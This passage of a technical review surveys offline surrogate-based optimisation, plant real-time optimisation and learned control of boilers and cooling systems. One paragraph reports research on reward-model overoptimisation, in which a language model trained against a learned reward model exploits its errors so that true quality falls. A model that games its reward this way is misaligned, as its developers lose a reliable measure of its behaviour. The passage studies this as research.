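| Ant | 60 body dimensions of a robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 | 1.214 |
| D'Kitty | 56 body dimensions of a robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.906 |
| Hopper | 5,126 weights of a robot's controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.056 | 1.586 |
| TF Bind 10 | 10 letters of DNA | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 | 0.670 |
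| ChEMBL | A molecule | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 | 0.653 |
| NAS | A neural network's architecture | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 | 1.079 |
| TF Bind 8 | 8 letters of DNA | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.986 |
| Superconductor | A chemical formula | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 | 0.506 |

On Ant, gradient ascent started from the 128 best visible records and made them worse. COMs scored more than three times as high as gradient ascent. The best of the other methods, an evolutionary search called CMA-ES, averaged 1.214, but this average is not dependable because the standard deviation between runs was 0.732.

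Pessimism did not improve the score on TF Bind 8, where the visible records include half of all possible sequences and the network rarely has to predict far from a sequence it has seen. On Superconductor, pessimism reduced the score. The oracle for that task is a random forest, so it cannot give an absurd formula an extremely low score. The benchmark may therefore penalise aggressive search too little there.

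The original COMs paper reported an average score of 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next-best method. Most of that lead came from one task, Hopper. Without it, the published scores average about 0.81 for COMs and about 0.80 for the runner-up, which generates designs from a desired score. According to *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (2024), later studies leave Hopper out because its implementation in Design-Bench has a bug.

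The best of 128 designs is also a generous measure for a plant, where operators may be willing to try only one or two new setpoints. Trabucco and colleagues also report the median design's score, which with COMs was 0.519 on Ant, 0.375 on Hopper and 0.386 on Superconductor, each below the best visible record. The COMs median was still much higher than the gradient ascent median on Ant (0.519 against 0.134) and D'Kitty (0.885 against 0.509).

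### True quality rises and then falls

In the benchmark comparison, gradient ascent ran for 200 steps and COMs for only 50, so some of the difference could come from the shorter search. To examine this, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues plotted the true score after every step. With an ordinary network, the score reached a good level and then fell as the search continued, whereas with COMs it stayed high, so the stopping point mattered much less. An engineer can't see the true score during an offline search, and the surrogate's prediction keeps rising after the true score has begun to fall.

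The same rise and fall occurs when developers train a language model to score highly under a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate its answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model as the truth. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point, with distance measured by the square root of the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) writes the curve as d(a − b log d), where d is that distance and a and b are fitted constants, which puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The same curve also fitted methods that train no separate reward model. Pessimism does not always prevent overoptimisation. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026),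 more conservative offline training led to more exploitation of the reward model when training later continued online.

### Newer methods and criticism of the benchmark

COMs are no longer among the strongest methods. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, using the same best-of-128 score. These are some of the results:

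| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |
| Learning to rank | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |

COMs beat gradient ascent only on the two robot tasks. They no longer lead on TF Bind 10, which is not surprising, since the earlier score had a standard deviation of 0.136.

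Qian and colleagues' own method, UGTL, links records into paths that lead from poor designs to better ones. The paths use short steps and favour the direction in which an ensemble of networks predicts improvement. A generative model learns from these paths and produces new ones intended to reach designs better than any in the records. UGTL's margins over other methods are often small, and Qian and colleagues took most of the competing scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods.

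Their theory explains why the surrogate needs to be accurate only where the search goes. Suppose gradient descent takes T steps on a convex function, and the surrogate's gradient is within ζ of the true one at every point it visits. The answer's true value is then within

(G + ζ)R/√T + ζR

of the minimum, where G is the steepest true slope and R is the width of the search region. More steps shrink the first part, but the second remains. Errors away from the path don't matter. The difficulty is that the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows it before training. Qian and colleagues say that the theory motivated UGTL but does not prove that it works.

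Learning to rank trains the surrogate to put designs in the right order, whatever values it predicts. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason to do this by proving that a surrogate's choice is within ε of the best on every possible list of candidates if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε.

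Some criticisms concern Design-Bench itself. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* leaves out its ChEMBL task because almost all methods get the same score, and its NAS task because exact evaluation takes too much computing. Design-Bench also hardly tests whether a search stays better than the recorded designs throughout, which matters when nobody knows at which step to stop. *SOO-Bench* (Qian et al., 2025), a newer benchmark, responds to this weakness.

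The learned oracles are a further problem. *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models* (2022) warns that a model trained to approximate the true function has its own adversarial examples. A method can then score well by finding designs that the oracle also overrates. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) still uses neural networks as oracles for two of its three tasks, and describes its oracles as proxies for true performance.

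### Pessimism compared with a data-region constraint

A data-region constraint needs only the recorded inputs. Engineers can add it to any surrogate, including boosted trees, and tighten it without retraining. COMs also need the recorded results, a differentiable surrogate, and a good idea of how the final search will work. If engineers train with 50 steps of gradient ascent from the recorded inputs and then run a genetic algorithm over the whole box, the algorithm may find inputs with overly optimistic predictions that the training never reached.

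The two approaches are nevertheless related. *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* (2023) connects COMs with models that learn to assign low energy to inputs like the data and high energy elsewhere. If the energy is −f̂, the COMs penalty is the average energy of the records minus that of the end points, and these models are trained to reduce the same difference. The conservative network's single output therefore has to both predict results and indicate whether an input resembles the data.

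A conservative surrogate's forecasts are hard to use because they include a deliberate bias. If it predicts a 1% fuel saving, engineers would need a separate unbiased model to estimate the real saving. A data-region constraint does not change the predictions, so any overestimates inside the region remain.

The convex hull constraint excludes every design outside the hull, including good ones. In the one-variable example, the hull of the records runs from 0 to 1, so the solver would return x = 1 and score 3. A conservative surrogate does better with any cap between 1.5 and about 3.9, and worse with a looser one. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a test function with records from −1.5 to 1.5. Outside that range, the true score is about 1.7 near x = 1.85 but only 0.4 near x = 2.58. A hull would exclude both areas, while a simple threshold on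 the paper's optimistic surrogate accepts designs in both.

Both approaches are hard to tune without new trials. Engineers can set a boundary that admits, say, 95% of held-back records, but this doesn't show how far outside the data the surrogate remains accurate. Ordinary held-back records help even less with COMs, because surrogates that agree within the data can differ greatly beyond it. Engineers could copy the benchmark by hiding their best records, training on the rest and checking whether the search moves towards the hidden ones. This tests the search only as far as the best records, and the right cap may differ further out.

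A simulator makes better checks possible. Suppose a surrogate badly overrates one design in a thousand and always ranks those designs highest. A solver that picks the highest prediction from a thousand random designs will then choose an overrated one about 63% of the time. Ma and Zhao recommend repeating the selection many times and evaluating only the winners in the simulator. If 59 winners in a row are sound, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of selections fail. Reaching the same confidence by checking random designs would take about 60,000 evaluations without a failure.

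Ma and Zhao tested this kind of check on 432 surrogates, in tasks where they knew every candidate's true score. The rank correlation between the check's results and the quality of the surrogate's choices was at least 0.80, whereas the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33. A check's result no longer applies once engineers retrain the surrogate or the candidates change.

Plant problems also have limits and targets, which COMs do not address. A pessimistic model has to err in a chosen direction, but for a target such as a power output of exactly 390 MW, a prediction can be too high or too low. A data-region constraint applies to every surrogate in the problem at once, so engineers don't have to choose a direction for each one.

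*Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats unfamiliar designs and designs that break a limit as separate risks. If a design is familiar but breaks a limit, the search takes a larger step to get past it. If a design is unfamiliar, the search steps back even when the design appears to satisfy the limits, because the model may be wrong about that too. The method learns the limits from past designs that broke them. A plant archive may contain few such records, since operators try to keep the plant within its limits.

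## A simulated chemical reactor: correcting the answer with measurements and controllers

Engineers who can run the plant at a recommended setpoint can measure the result, correct the model and optimise again. Researchers often test this kind of method on the Williams-Otto reactor, a simulated stirred tank with two feeds, A and B. Three reactions take place in the simulated plant:

A + B → C

B + C → P + E

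C + P → G

The optimiser chooses the reactor temperature and the flow of B, while the flow of A is a disturbance. Krishnamoorthy (2024), in *ECCBO*, defines the profit as

profit = (1043.38 x_P + 20.92 x_E)(F_A + F_B) − 79.23 F_A − 118.34 F_B

where F_A and F_B are the feed flows and x_P and x_E are the mass fractions of P and E in the reactor. P is worth about fifty times as much as E, and G earns nothing. Heating the reactor speeds up all three reactions, but it speeds up the third one most, and that reaction destroys P.

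In the standard test, the engineers' model has only two reactions:

A + 2B → P + E

A + B + P → G

Each of these is the sum of two real reactions, with the intermediate C left out. The model has two adjustable rate constants, but adjusting them cannot restore the missing step. Engineers call such a difference plant-model mismatch.

### Why refitting can settle in the wrong place

Conventional real-time optimisation software alternates between refitting the model's parameters and solving for new setpoints. Bonvin, François and Bunin (2013) report in *Real-Time Optimization of Chemical Processes* that this approach does not converge to the plant optimum on the Williams-Otto reactor.

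An invented plant with one setpoint, u, shows why. Its true profit is 8u − u², so the best setting is u = 4, with a profit of 16. The engineers' model predicts a profit of θu − ½u², which curves less sharply than the true profit. After each trial, they choose θ to match the measured profit, which gives θ = 8 − ½u. They then use the model's optimum, u = θ, as the next setting.

Starting from u = 2, the settings are 7, 4.5, 5.75, 5.13 and so on, and they settle at 5.33. There the model predicts the measured profit exactly, so further refitting changes nothing. But the refit matched the height of the profit curve and left its slope wrong, so the plant earns only 14.2 and would earn more at a lower u.

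Even if the plant starts at its optimum, u = 4, the refit gives θ = 6 and the solver moves the plant to u = 6. The two-step approach can stay at the plant optimum only if a single set of parameters both fits the measurements there and puts the model's optimum there, a condition called model adequacy. In this example, the fit requires θ = 6 and the optimum requires θ = 4, so the model is inadequate.

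### Modifier adaptation

Modifier adaptation leaves the model's parameters alone and corrects the optimisation problem. del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization*, write the problem at step k as

minimise G₀(u) + λ₀ᵀu

subject to Gᵢ(u) + εᵢ + λᵢᵀ(u − u_k) ≤ 0

G₀ is the model's cost, each Gᵢ is a constraint predicted by the model, and u_k holds the current setpoints. The offset εᵢ is the measured value of constraint i minus its predicted value. Each λ is the plant's gradient (its slope with respect to each setpoint) minus the model's. With these corrections, the modelled constraints match the plant's in value and slope at u_k, and the modelled cost matches the plant's in slope.

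Suppose the engineers fix θ at 6 in the one-setpoint example. The model's optimum is then u = 6, where its slope is 0 and the plant's is −4. Adding −4u to the predicted profit to correct this difference moves the optimum to u = 2. The original model's slope equals the plant's there, so the correction becomes zero and the solver returns to 6. The search would alternate between 6 and 2 indefinitely.

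A filter prevents this by blending each new correction with the previous one. With equal weights, the first correction is −2, and the solver moves to u = 4 and stays there. Bonvin and colleagues report that modifier adaptation also reaches the plant optimum on the Williams-Otto reactor, using the same two-reaction model that failed before.

The theory guarantees only that if the method converges and the measured gradients are right, the final point satisfies the plant's own Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The method may not converge, and the settings it tries on the way may break limits.

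The modelled profit must also curve downward at the plant optimum. If it curved upward in the example, correcting its slope at u = 4 would give that setting the lowest modelled profit nearby. Faulwasser and Bonvin, in *On the Use of Second-Order Modifiers for Real-Time Optimization*, also correct the curvature, which lets engineers check whether the final point is a local optimum of the plant.

### What it costs to measure a gradient

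With two setpoints and two constraints, modifier adaptation needs eight corrections: two offsets and six slopes. The offsets come from measurements at the current setting. The simplest way to estimate the slopes is to move each setpoint a little in turn, wait for the plant to settle and measure again. del Rio Chanona and colleagues say that estimating the slopes is the method's biggest burden.

A larger move makes the estimated slope less sensitive to measurement noise but more biased by the curvature of profit. If every profit measurement in the example has a random error of 0.1, a move of 0.1 gives a slope with a typical error of 1.4, which is useless near the optimum because the true slope there is close to zero. A move of 1 reduces that error to 0.14, but profit curves over that distance, so the estimated slope is too low by 1 and the search would settle at u = 3.5 instead of 4.

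In a doctoral thesis, Marchetti (2009) avoided some of the extra trials by estimating gradients from settings the optimiser had already visited. An upper bound on the gradient error limits the choice of the next setting, so each new setting must also provide useful data for estimating gradients.

Engineers can sometimes manage without gradients. In a simulated reactor that Bonvin and colleagues describe, refitting two rate constants left a large loss, while correcting only the constraint offsets recovered most of it. Correcting offsets can work well when the best setting is where several limits meet, because the offsets show where those limits are.

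The same group used offsets alone on a real stack of six fuel cells. In one version, they waited for the temperature to settle and updated the setpoints every 30 minutes. In another, they updated the setpoints every 10 seconds and treated the slow temperature change as drift.

### False optima inside the data

The Williams-Otto model is wrong because it lacks a reaction. A neural network can represent almost any curve, but after training it may still have the wrong slope or curvature where the search relies on them. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) tested this on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate. The training data covered exactly the range the solver could search, so the solver could not go beyond the range of the data.

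Dake and colleagues compared two kinds of surrogate. The hybrid kept the plant's mass balances and used networks only for the two reaction rates, while the black-box model learned the whole reactor. Errors on validation data were about 2% for the hybrid and 5% for the black box. When they ran the recommended settings on the simulated plant, those from the worst hybrid lost just over 30% of the achievable profit and those from the worst black box lost more than 50%.

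Equations of the correct form, fitted to a small part of the same data with 1% noise, lost only 1.3%, so the data did not cause the networks' larger loss. Thin margins probably made the networks' errors more expensive. At the plant's best setting, profit is 7.4% of revenue, so a 2% error in predicted revenue equals about 27% of the profit.

Dake and colleagues trained 20 networks of each kind from different random starts, and their predicted concentrations were almost identical. The researchers conclude that nothing a practitioner could compute from the data would reveal the problem. However, an engineer could run the search on all 20 networks and compare the recommended setpoints. Those setpoints must have differed a good deal, because they led to widely different profits even though the plant has only one optimum.

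Modifier adaptation might not fix such a surrogate. One hybrid had an optimum close to a saddle point, where the surface curves up in one direction and down in another. Dake and colleagues say gradient corrections would fail to converge there.

### Limiting the next move

With a step-size trust region, the software decides how far the next trial can move by calculating

ratio = actual improvement / predicted improvement

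A ratio near 1 means the model was accurate over that distance, so the next move can be longer. If the ratio is low or negative, the plant returns to the previous setting and the next move is shorter.

In this example, the plant's profit is 8u − u², and the model is a straight line with the correct slope. The search doubles the limit if the ratio is above 0.75. If the ratio is below 0.25, it rejects the move and halves the limit.

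| Current u | Limit | Trial u | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | Accept, double the limit |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | Accept, keep the limit |
| 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | −2 | −1.00 | Reject, halve the limit |
| 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | Reject, halve the limit |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Accept, keep the limit |

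The search finds the optimum, but only after running the plant at one setting that is worse than the previous one and another that is no better. Noise also matters more towards the end. If each measurement has an error of 0.2, the difference between two measurements has a typical error of 0.28, which is larger than the last gain in the table.

Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona (2021), in *Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes*, combine this limit with a safety margin. They fit one Gaussian process to cheap runs of an imperfect model and use another to correct it with scarce plant measurements:

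plant = scale × model + correction

The predicted value of each constraint must then satisfy

mean + r × standard deviation ≤ 0, with r = √((1 − α)/α)

where α is the accepted probability of breaking the limit. For α = 0.1, r is 3. This margin assumes that the mean and standard deviation are right. Petsagkourakis and colleagues show with the function x sin x that even a band of ten standard deviations can be unreliable away from the data, which is why they also limit the step.

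The test used a simulated photobioreactor, a vessel in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment under artificial light. The optimiser chose the light level and the nitrate feed in each of six stages, giving twelve variables. The imperfect model left out the slowing of growth by too much light. Constraints limited the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass.

Some runs still broke a constraint. The paper plots the violations without counting them, but reports that the full method had the fewest. Without the safety margin, there were more violations, and progress was slower because the search repeatedly had to go back. Without the step limit, the objective rose quickly, but the search often broke constraints, including the nitrate limit, which it far exceeded. With the step limit and safety margin but no imperfect model, violations were less frequent than in either of these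 cases, but the search made much slower progress.

### Setpoints that clash with the controllers

A plant may be unable to hold a setpoint even when the model is correct, as with the fired heater whose fuel valve was already fully open. Control loops that affect each other can reach the limits of their actuators surprisingly soon.

In a furnace with two neighbouring zones, each with its own heater, one extra unit of power might warm a heater's own zone by 1 °C and the other zone by 0.9 °C. To warm the first zone by 1 °C and hold the second steady, the first heater's power must rise by 5.3 units and the second's must fall by 4.7. If the second heater's power can fall by only three units, the plant cannot reach a setpoint one degree away.

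The two loops also disturb each other on the way. When the first adds power, the second zone gets too hot, so its controller cuts power, which cools the first zone again. Control engineers measure this interaction with the relative gain array. Its diagonal entries here are 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3. Values close to 1 would mean that the loops hardly affect each other.

In *Batch-to-batch optimization of an industrial reactor using modifier adaptation*, Aboelnour, Bouaswaig and Engell (2025) simulated a similar conflict in a reactor based on a process at the chemical company BASF. Each batch starts with a charge of catalyst. A reactant gas then flows in and reacts, releasing heat. The optimiser chooses the temperature setpoint and the mass of catalyst. One controller holds the temperature by heating or cooling, and another holds the pressure by adjusting the gas feed.

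More catalyst and a higher temperature shorten the batch but release heat faster. Once cooling reaches its maximum of 5,000 kW, the temperature controller cannot increase it further. The pressure controller does not respond to temperature, so it keeps feeding gas when the feed should slow, and the temperature overshoots its setpoint.

The optimisation problem limits the highest temperature and pressure reached during the batch, so whether a setting is permissible depends on the controllers as well as the chemistry. Aboelnour and colleagues note that the best setting depends on how the controllers are tuned. Engineers who retune them might need to search again.

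The optimiser's model lacks one of the plant's three reactions. It fits the plant well at the starting point of 430 K and 60 kg of catalyst, but running the plant at the model's optimum would be unsafe and give product outside specification. Aboelnour and colleagues instead used modifier adaptation, estimating gradients from quadratic curves fitted to earlier batches. In the run they describe in detail, the search came close to the plant optimum of 451.1 K and 94.6 kg within ten steps.

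They repeated the search 200 times with different noise. It came close to the best profit in 99% of runs and took 11.3 batches on average, while an older version of the algorithm did so in 87% of runs and took 18.2 batches. However, about 0.25% of the newer version's batches broke a limit slightly, compared with 0.11% for the older version. Aboelnour and colleagues recommend replacing the separate controllers with one that coordinates both quantities, which could allow better settings.

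A plant can also break a limit while moving between two permissible steady states. In *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption*, Rebello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) simulated a unit that separates methane from carbon dioxide. A bed of solid material repeatedly adsorbs carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. A neural network predicted the steady state to within 1.7 percentage points at five successive optima, all of which met their limits.

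Rebello and colleagues applied each new set of setpoints in a single step. After the first change, methane purity fell to 74% and stayed below its 90% limit for three cycles. After the third, carbon dioxide purity was below its 85% limit for seven cycles. Changing the setpoints gradually might have avoided this, but the steady-state optimisation problem did not include how the plant moves from one operating point to the next.

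At another recommended setting, the unit did not fully settle. Part of the gas from each cycle is recycled into the next, and with a large recycle the carbon dioxide recovery alternated between two values about three percentage points apart. Rebello and colleagues then added a limit on the recycle to the optimisation problem.

### Letting controllers hold the limits

Krishnamoorthy's ECCBO (Bayesian optimisation with embedded constraint control) uses the controllers to handle the constraints. In ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the software fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and chooses each new trial by weighing the predicted result against the uncertainty of that prediction. Some trials can therefore violate constraints that the software has not yet learned.

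Suppose that each limit has the form g ≥ 0. ECCBO gives each g its own feedback controller, which adjusts one of the plant's inputs until

g = z, with z between 0 and some upper value

The optimiser searches over z and any inputs the controllers don't use. If z = 0, the plant runs exactly at the limit, and a larger z leaves a margin. The Gaussian process has to predict only the cost, because the optimiser can't choose a value of z that sets a controller target beyond the limit.

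The paper's only test is on the Williams-Otto reactor. The mass fraction of A must not exceed 0.12 and that of G must not exceed 0.08. One controller adjusts the temperature to hold G at a setpoint between 0.07 and 0.08. Another adjusts the flow of B to hold A at a setpoint between 0.07 and 0.12.

The simulation began with 1 kg/s of feed A, and the optimiser found that the best setpoint for A was below its limit. At 10 hours the feed rose to 1.9 kg/s, and the optimiser moved the setpoint to the new optimum, 0.12. At 25 hours the feed returned to 1 kg/s, and the optimiser went straight back to the earlier optimum, because the Gaussian process takes the feed rate as an input and already had data at 1 kg/s.

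Krishnamoorthy calls the method "inherently safe" and proves that the total violation is zero no matter how the optimiser chooses its trials. The proof follows almost directly from assuming perfect control, meaning that every controller eventually reaches its setpoint. It also counts only violations at steady state, so it leaves out the period after the feed jumped at 10 hours, when the reactor temporarily broke a limit. Engineers could allow for such temporary violations by capping the setpoint for A at, say, 0.115, though this would reduce profit somewhat.

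Perfect control is possible only if the inputs can move far enough. The optimiser can choose any two setpoints within fixed ranges, and some combinations may need a temperature or flow that the equipment cannot supply. Krishnamoorthy advises against using an input with tight bounds to enforce an important limit, and recommends the relative gain array for choosing which input controls which limit so that the control loops interact little. The method also needs measurements of every limited quantity while the plant runs. It could not control the by-product in the BASF reactor, because the laboratory measures the by-product only after the batch.

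In an earlier study, Krishnamoorthy and Doyle tried two other kinds of Bayesian optimisation on the same reactor. One often tested settings well outside the limits. The other avoided such settings but needed a carefully calibrated Gaussian process for each constraint. ECCBO avoids that calibration by relying on the controllers, so its safety depends on how well they work.

### Refitting a surrogate with new samples

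Rebello and colleagues also raised the carbon dioxide content of the gas entering their separation unit from 40% to 50%, and methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%. The network kept predicting 92.3% because feed composition was not one of its inputs, so rerunning the optimisation would have returned the same setpoints.

To detect this kind of change, the software adds up the relative shortfall in purity after each cycle. It starts retraining when the total reaches 0.20, as it would after 20 cycles with a 1% shortfall. In this test, the total also had to stay above 0.20 for five cycles before retraining began. Rebello and colleagues then ran 45 settings around the current one, 43 of which reached a steady state, and continued training the network on those results.

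The new optimum had a predicted purity of 92.2% but a true purity of 90.3%, so the prediction was 1.9 percentage points too high. The setting met the 90% limit only because the solver's purity constraint was two percentage points stricter.

In the simulation, every sample could start from a saved state of the unit, but a real unit would have to run the samples one after another. Each sample needs 18 cycles of about 13 minutes to settle, so 45 samples would take roughly a week, and much of the gas would probably be out of specification during that time. Rebello and colleagues report only four cycles below the limit after the new setpoints took effect, but this count excludes the sampling.

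New samples can also come from the wrong conditions. In another test, the bed gradually lost half its capacity. When the retraining samples came from a range of capacities, the network fitted a compromise between them, and purity ended at 88.6%, below the limit. When all the samples came from the final capacity, purity ended at 92.6%. Validation errors were almost the same in both cases, so engineers could not have used them to detect the problem. Engineers would need a simulator to use the second approach, because they cannot sample a real bed at a capacity it has not yet reached.

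The dynamic constraint learning method that Öztekin and colleagues published in July 2026 has no new measurements to refit on, so it can't reject a bad step by comparing the actual improvement with the predicted one.

This makes it hard to know when to stop the search. On the food-aid problem, the search found its best basket on the second step, then moved to baskets costing up to 7% more before returning to it on the tenth. Öztekin and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule rarely takes effect and that they have no proof of convergence. They suggest that the method would suit plants where new measurements keep arriving, but did not test this.

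### When plant trials are too slow or too risky

Trials are useful only if the plant's conditions stay the same long enough for the search to finish. Aboelnour and colleagues fit quadratic curves, which need at least (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 measurements for n inputs, or six for two inputs, 21 for five and 91 for twelve. They consider the method practical for up to five inputs. On a plant that takes eight hours to settle, 21 trials take a week, and the feed or the weather may change several times before they finish.

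Batches can be even slower. Petsagkourakis and colleagues started their photobioreactor search from 13 batches that met every limit. At 240 hours each, these would occupy one real reactor for 130 days before the optimiser could produce its first recommendation.

A step-size trust region goes back to the previous setting after a bad trial, so it is unsuitable where one bad trial can do lasting harm. If a reaction releases heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, the result can be a thermal runaway, in which the rising temperature speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction releases more heat. The operators may then be unable to return to the previous setting. In such cases, engineers need to try the setting in a detailed simulator first, and approach any limit on the real plant in small steps.

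Trials on a hazardous plant can still be worthwhile if engineers change very little. Bonvin and colleagues describe a real one-tonne polymerisation reactor with a risk of runaway, where standard practice was to hold the temperature constant. The new recipe held it constant only for the first part of the batch, then let the heat of reaction warm the contents. From batch to batch, the engineers adjusted only the switching time, so that the temperature would reach its permitted maximum just as the batch ended. The first three batches took 78%, 72% and 65% of the original time.

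## Coal boilers and data-centre cooling: learned optimisation on working equipment

In offline reinforcement learning, engineers use plant records to train a policy, a function that takes the current measurements and returns the next control action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the total reward its actions earn over time, for example for saving energy. The search for good settings happens during training, so the plant doesn't need to run a solver, but training can still exploit prediction errors just as a solver can.

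Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, trained such policies for coal-fired power units and installed the system at four plants in China.

### A learned simulator of a coal-fired unit

DeepThermal's reward is weighted 80% towards combustion efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that the boiler uses, and 20% towards cutting nitrogen oxides. Breaking a limit on load, furnace pressure or temperature adds a penalty. Training keeps the expected total penalty below a set level, which discourages violations without ruling out any particular one.

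A unit can have more than 800 relevant sensors and about 100 control variables, mostly valves and baffles. Zhan and colleagues merged similar sensors and controls that work in the same way, which left 100 to 170 measurements and 30 to 50 actions. Merging the controls also prevented the policy from setting them against one another. The team trained on one to two years of records and left out older ones because the equipment had changed.

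The policy is trained on a simulator learned from the same records, an LSTM network with three blocks that model grinding the coal, burning it and raising steam. Each block passes information to the next, in the order of the real process. The simulator's published accuracy is hard to interpret because its root-mean-square error is smaller than its mean absolute error, which is impossible on the same data. The figure reported as root-mean-square error may be a mean squared error.

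Two filters limit how much the policy learns from doubtful simulated data. The first adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and discards a simulated step if the predictions vary too much. Like the gas turbine's robustness test, this filter can miss predictions that are steady but wrong.

The second filter uses another network to estimate how common each combination of measurements and actions is in the records. If the estimate is below a threshold, the step stays in the training data with a smaller reward:

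reward used = predicted reward / (1 + κ × shortfall)

The shortfall is the distance below the threshold. With κ = 5, the value in the team's benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. Conservative objective models add pessimism through the surrogate's training loss, whereas DeepThermal reduces the reward and does not change the simulator.

Zhan and colleagues tested different thresholds on a simulated robot. Looser thresholds worked better with varied training data, and tighter ones worked better with data from a single policy. They report no such comparison for a boiler, so the plant results can't show how much either filter helped.

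### Advice to operators and tests of one to two hours

DeepThermal recommends boiler settings, and operators make the changes themselves through the existing control system. A screen in the control room shows the current and recommended value of each control, marking large differences in red and medium ones in yellow.

| Power station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in combustion efficiency (points) |
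|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

Raising a boiler's efficiency by half a percentage point from about 93% cuts its coal use by roughly 0.5%. Zhan and colleagues estimate that this saves more than 4,000 tonnes a year at a 600 MW unit.

Each gain in these before-and-after tests is the largest rise above the starting value, reached in about an hour. Efficiency varies from minute to minute, so its highest value would probably be above the starting value even if operators did nothing. If the readings had a random scatter of 0.2 points, the best of ten independent readings would average about 0.31 points above the start, as large as the smallest gain in the table. The paper does not give the actual scatter or compare the tests with periods of ordinary operation.

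Other measurements suggest that combustion did improve. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, and in the 300 MW test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. But engineers often calculate boiler efficiency from these same quantities, so the measurements may not be independent evidence.

The paper also doesn't report how often operators changed or ignored the advice, so it is unclear whether the policy's settings were all operable as given or operators corrected those that weren't.

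### Cooling trials at Google and at two Trane sites

Google's data-centre operators found that following the recommendations of its 2016 advisory system by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its replacement, which sends actions directly to the cooling equipment. The software discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checks them again. Operators can return to the old rules at any time. Google reports savings of about 30% relative to its past performance, but this comparison does not separate the software's effect from other changes.

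Another Google team, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), showed in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* why records from an existing controller can be a poor basis for a surrogate. They trained one model on data from three hours of random changes to fans and water valves, keeping the changes within a safe range and limiting their size at each 30-second step. They trained a second on a week of PID records, 56 times as much data. They controlled a server floor with each model for about a day.

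Under comparable conditions, fans and water cost 110 units with the first model and 118 with the second. The PID controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it, so a model could predict the air temperature from the water temperature without learning what the valve did. Fans and water cost 140 units with a third model, which was trained on three hours of data in which the controller always took the action that looked best. Each model was tested for only one day, but the result is consistent with the concern about the sulphur unit's secondary air, where a controller may also have affected the recorded data.

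Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the same problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They worked with Trane, a maker of building-control systems, at two sites where a learned policy controlled chiller plants, which supply cold water to cool buildings. The old controller followed fixed rules and often repeated the same settings, so neural networks trained on its data learned to predict energy use from the weather and load without using the settings. Their predictions had low error but were no use for choosing settings. The team detected this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data from their own policy, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much.

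Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 actions, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Ten networks predicted each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The software added one standard deviation to each prediction as a margin and discarded combinations that might break a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it tried a promising, uncertain one.

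The actions also had to satisfy 59 constraints of their own, and each action had a maximum step size. Facility managers had never needed to write down their limits so precisely. Some constraints conflicted, leaving no permitted action, while others banned settings the old controller was already using. Luo and colleagues had to revise the list with Trane during the trials.

If no action remained, or the policy broke a limit by too much, control returned automatically to the old rules. Trane's staff and the research team could also switch the policy off. The building's control system made its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it on.

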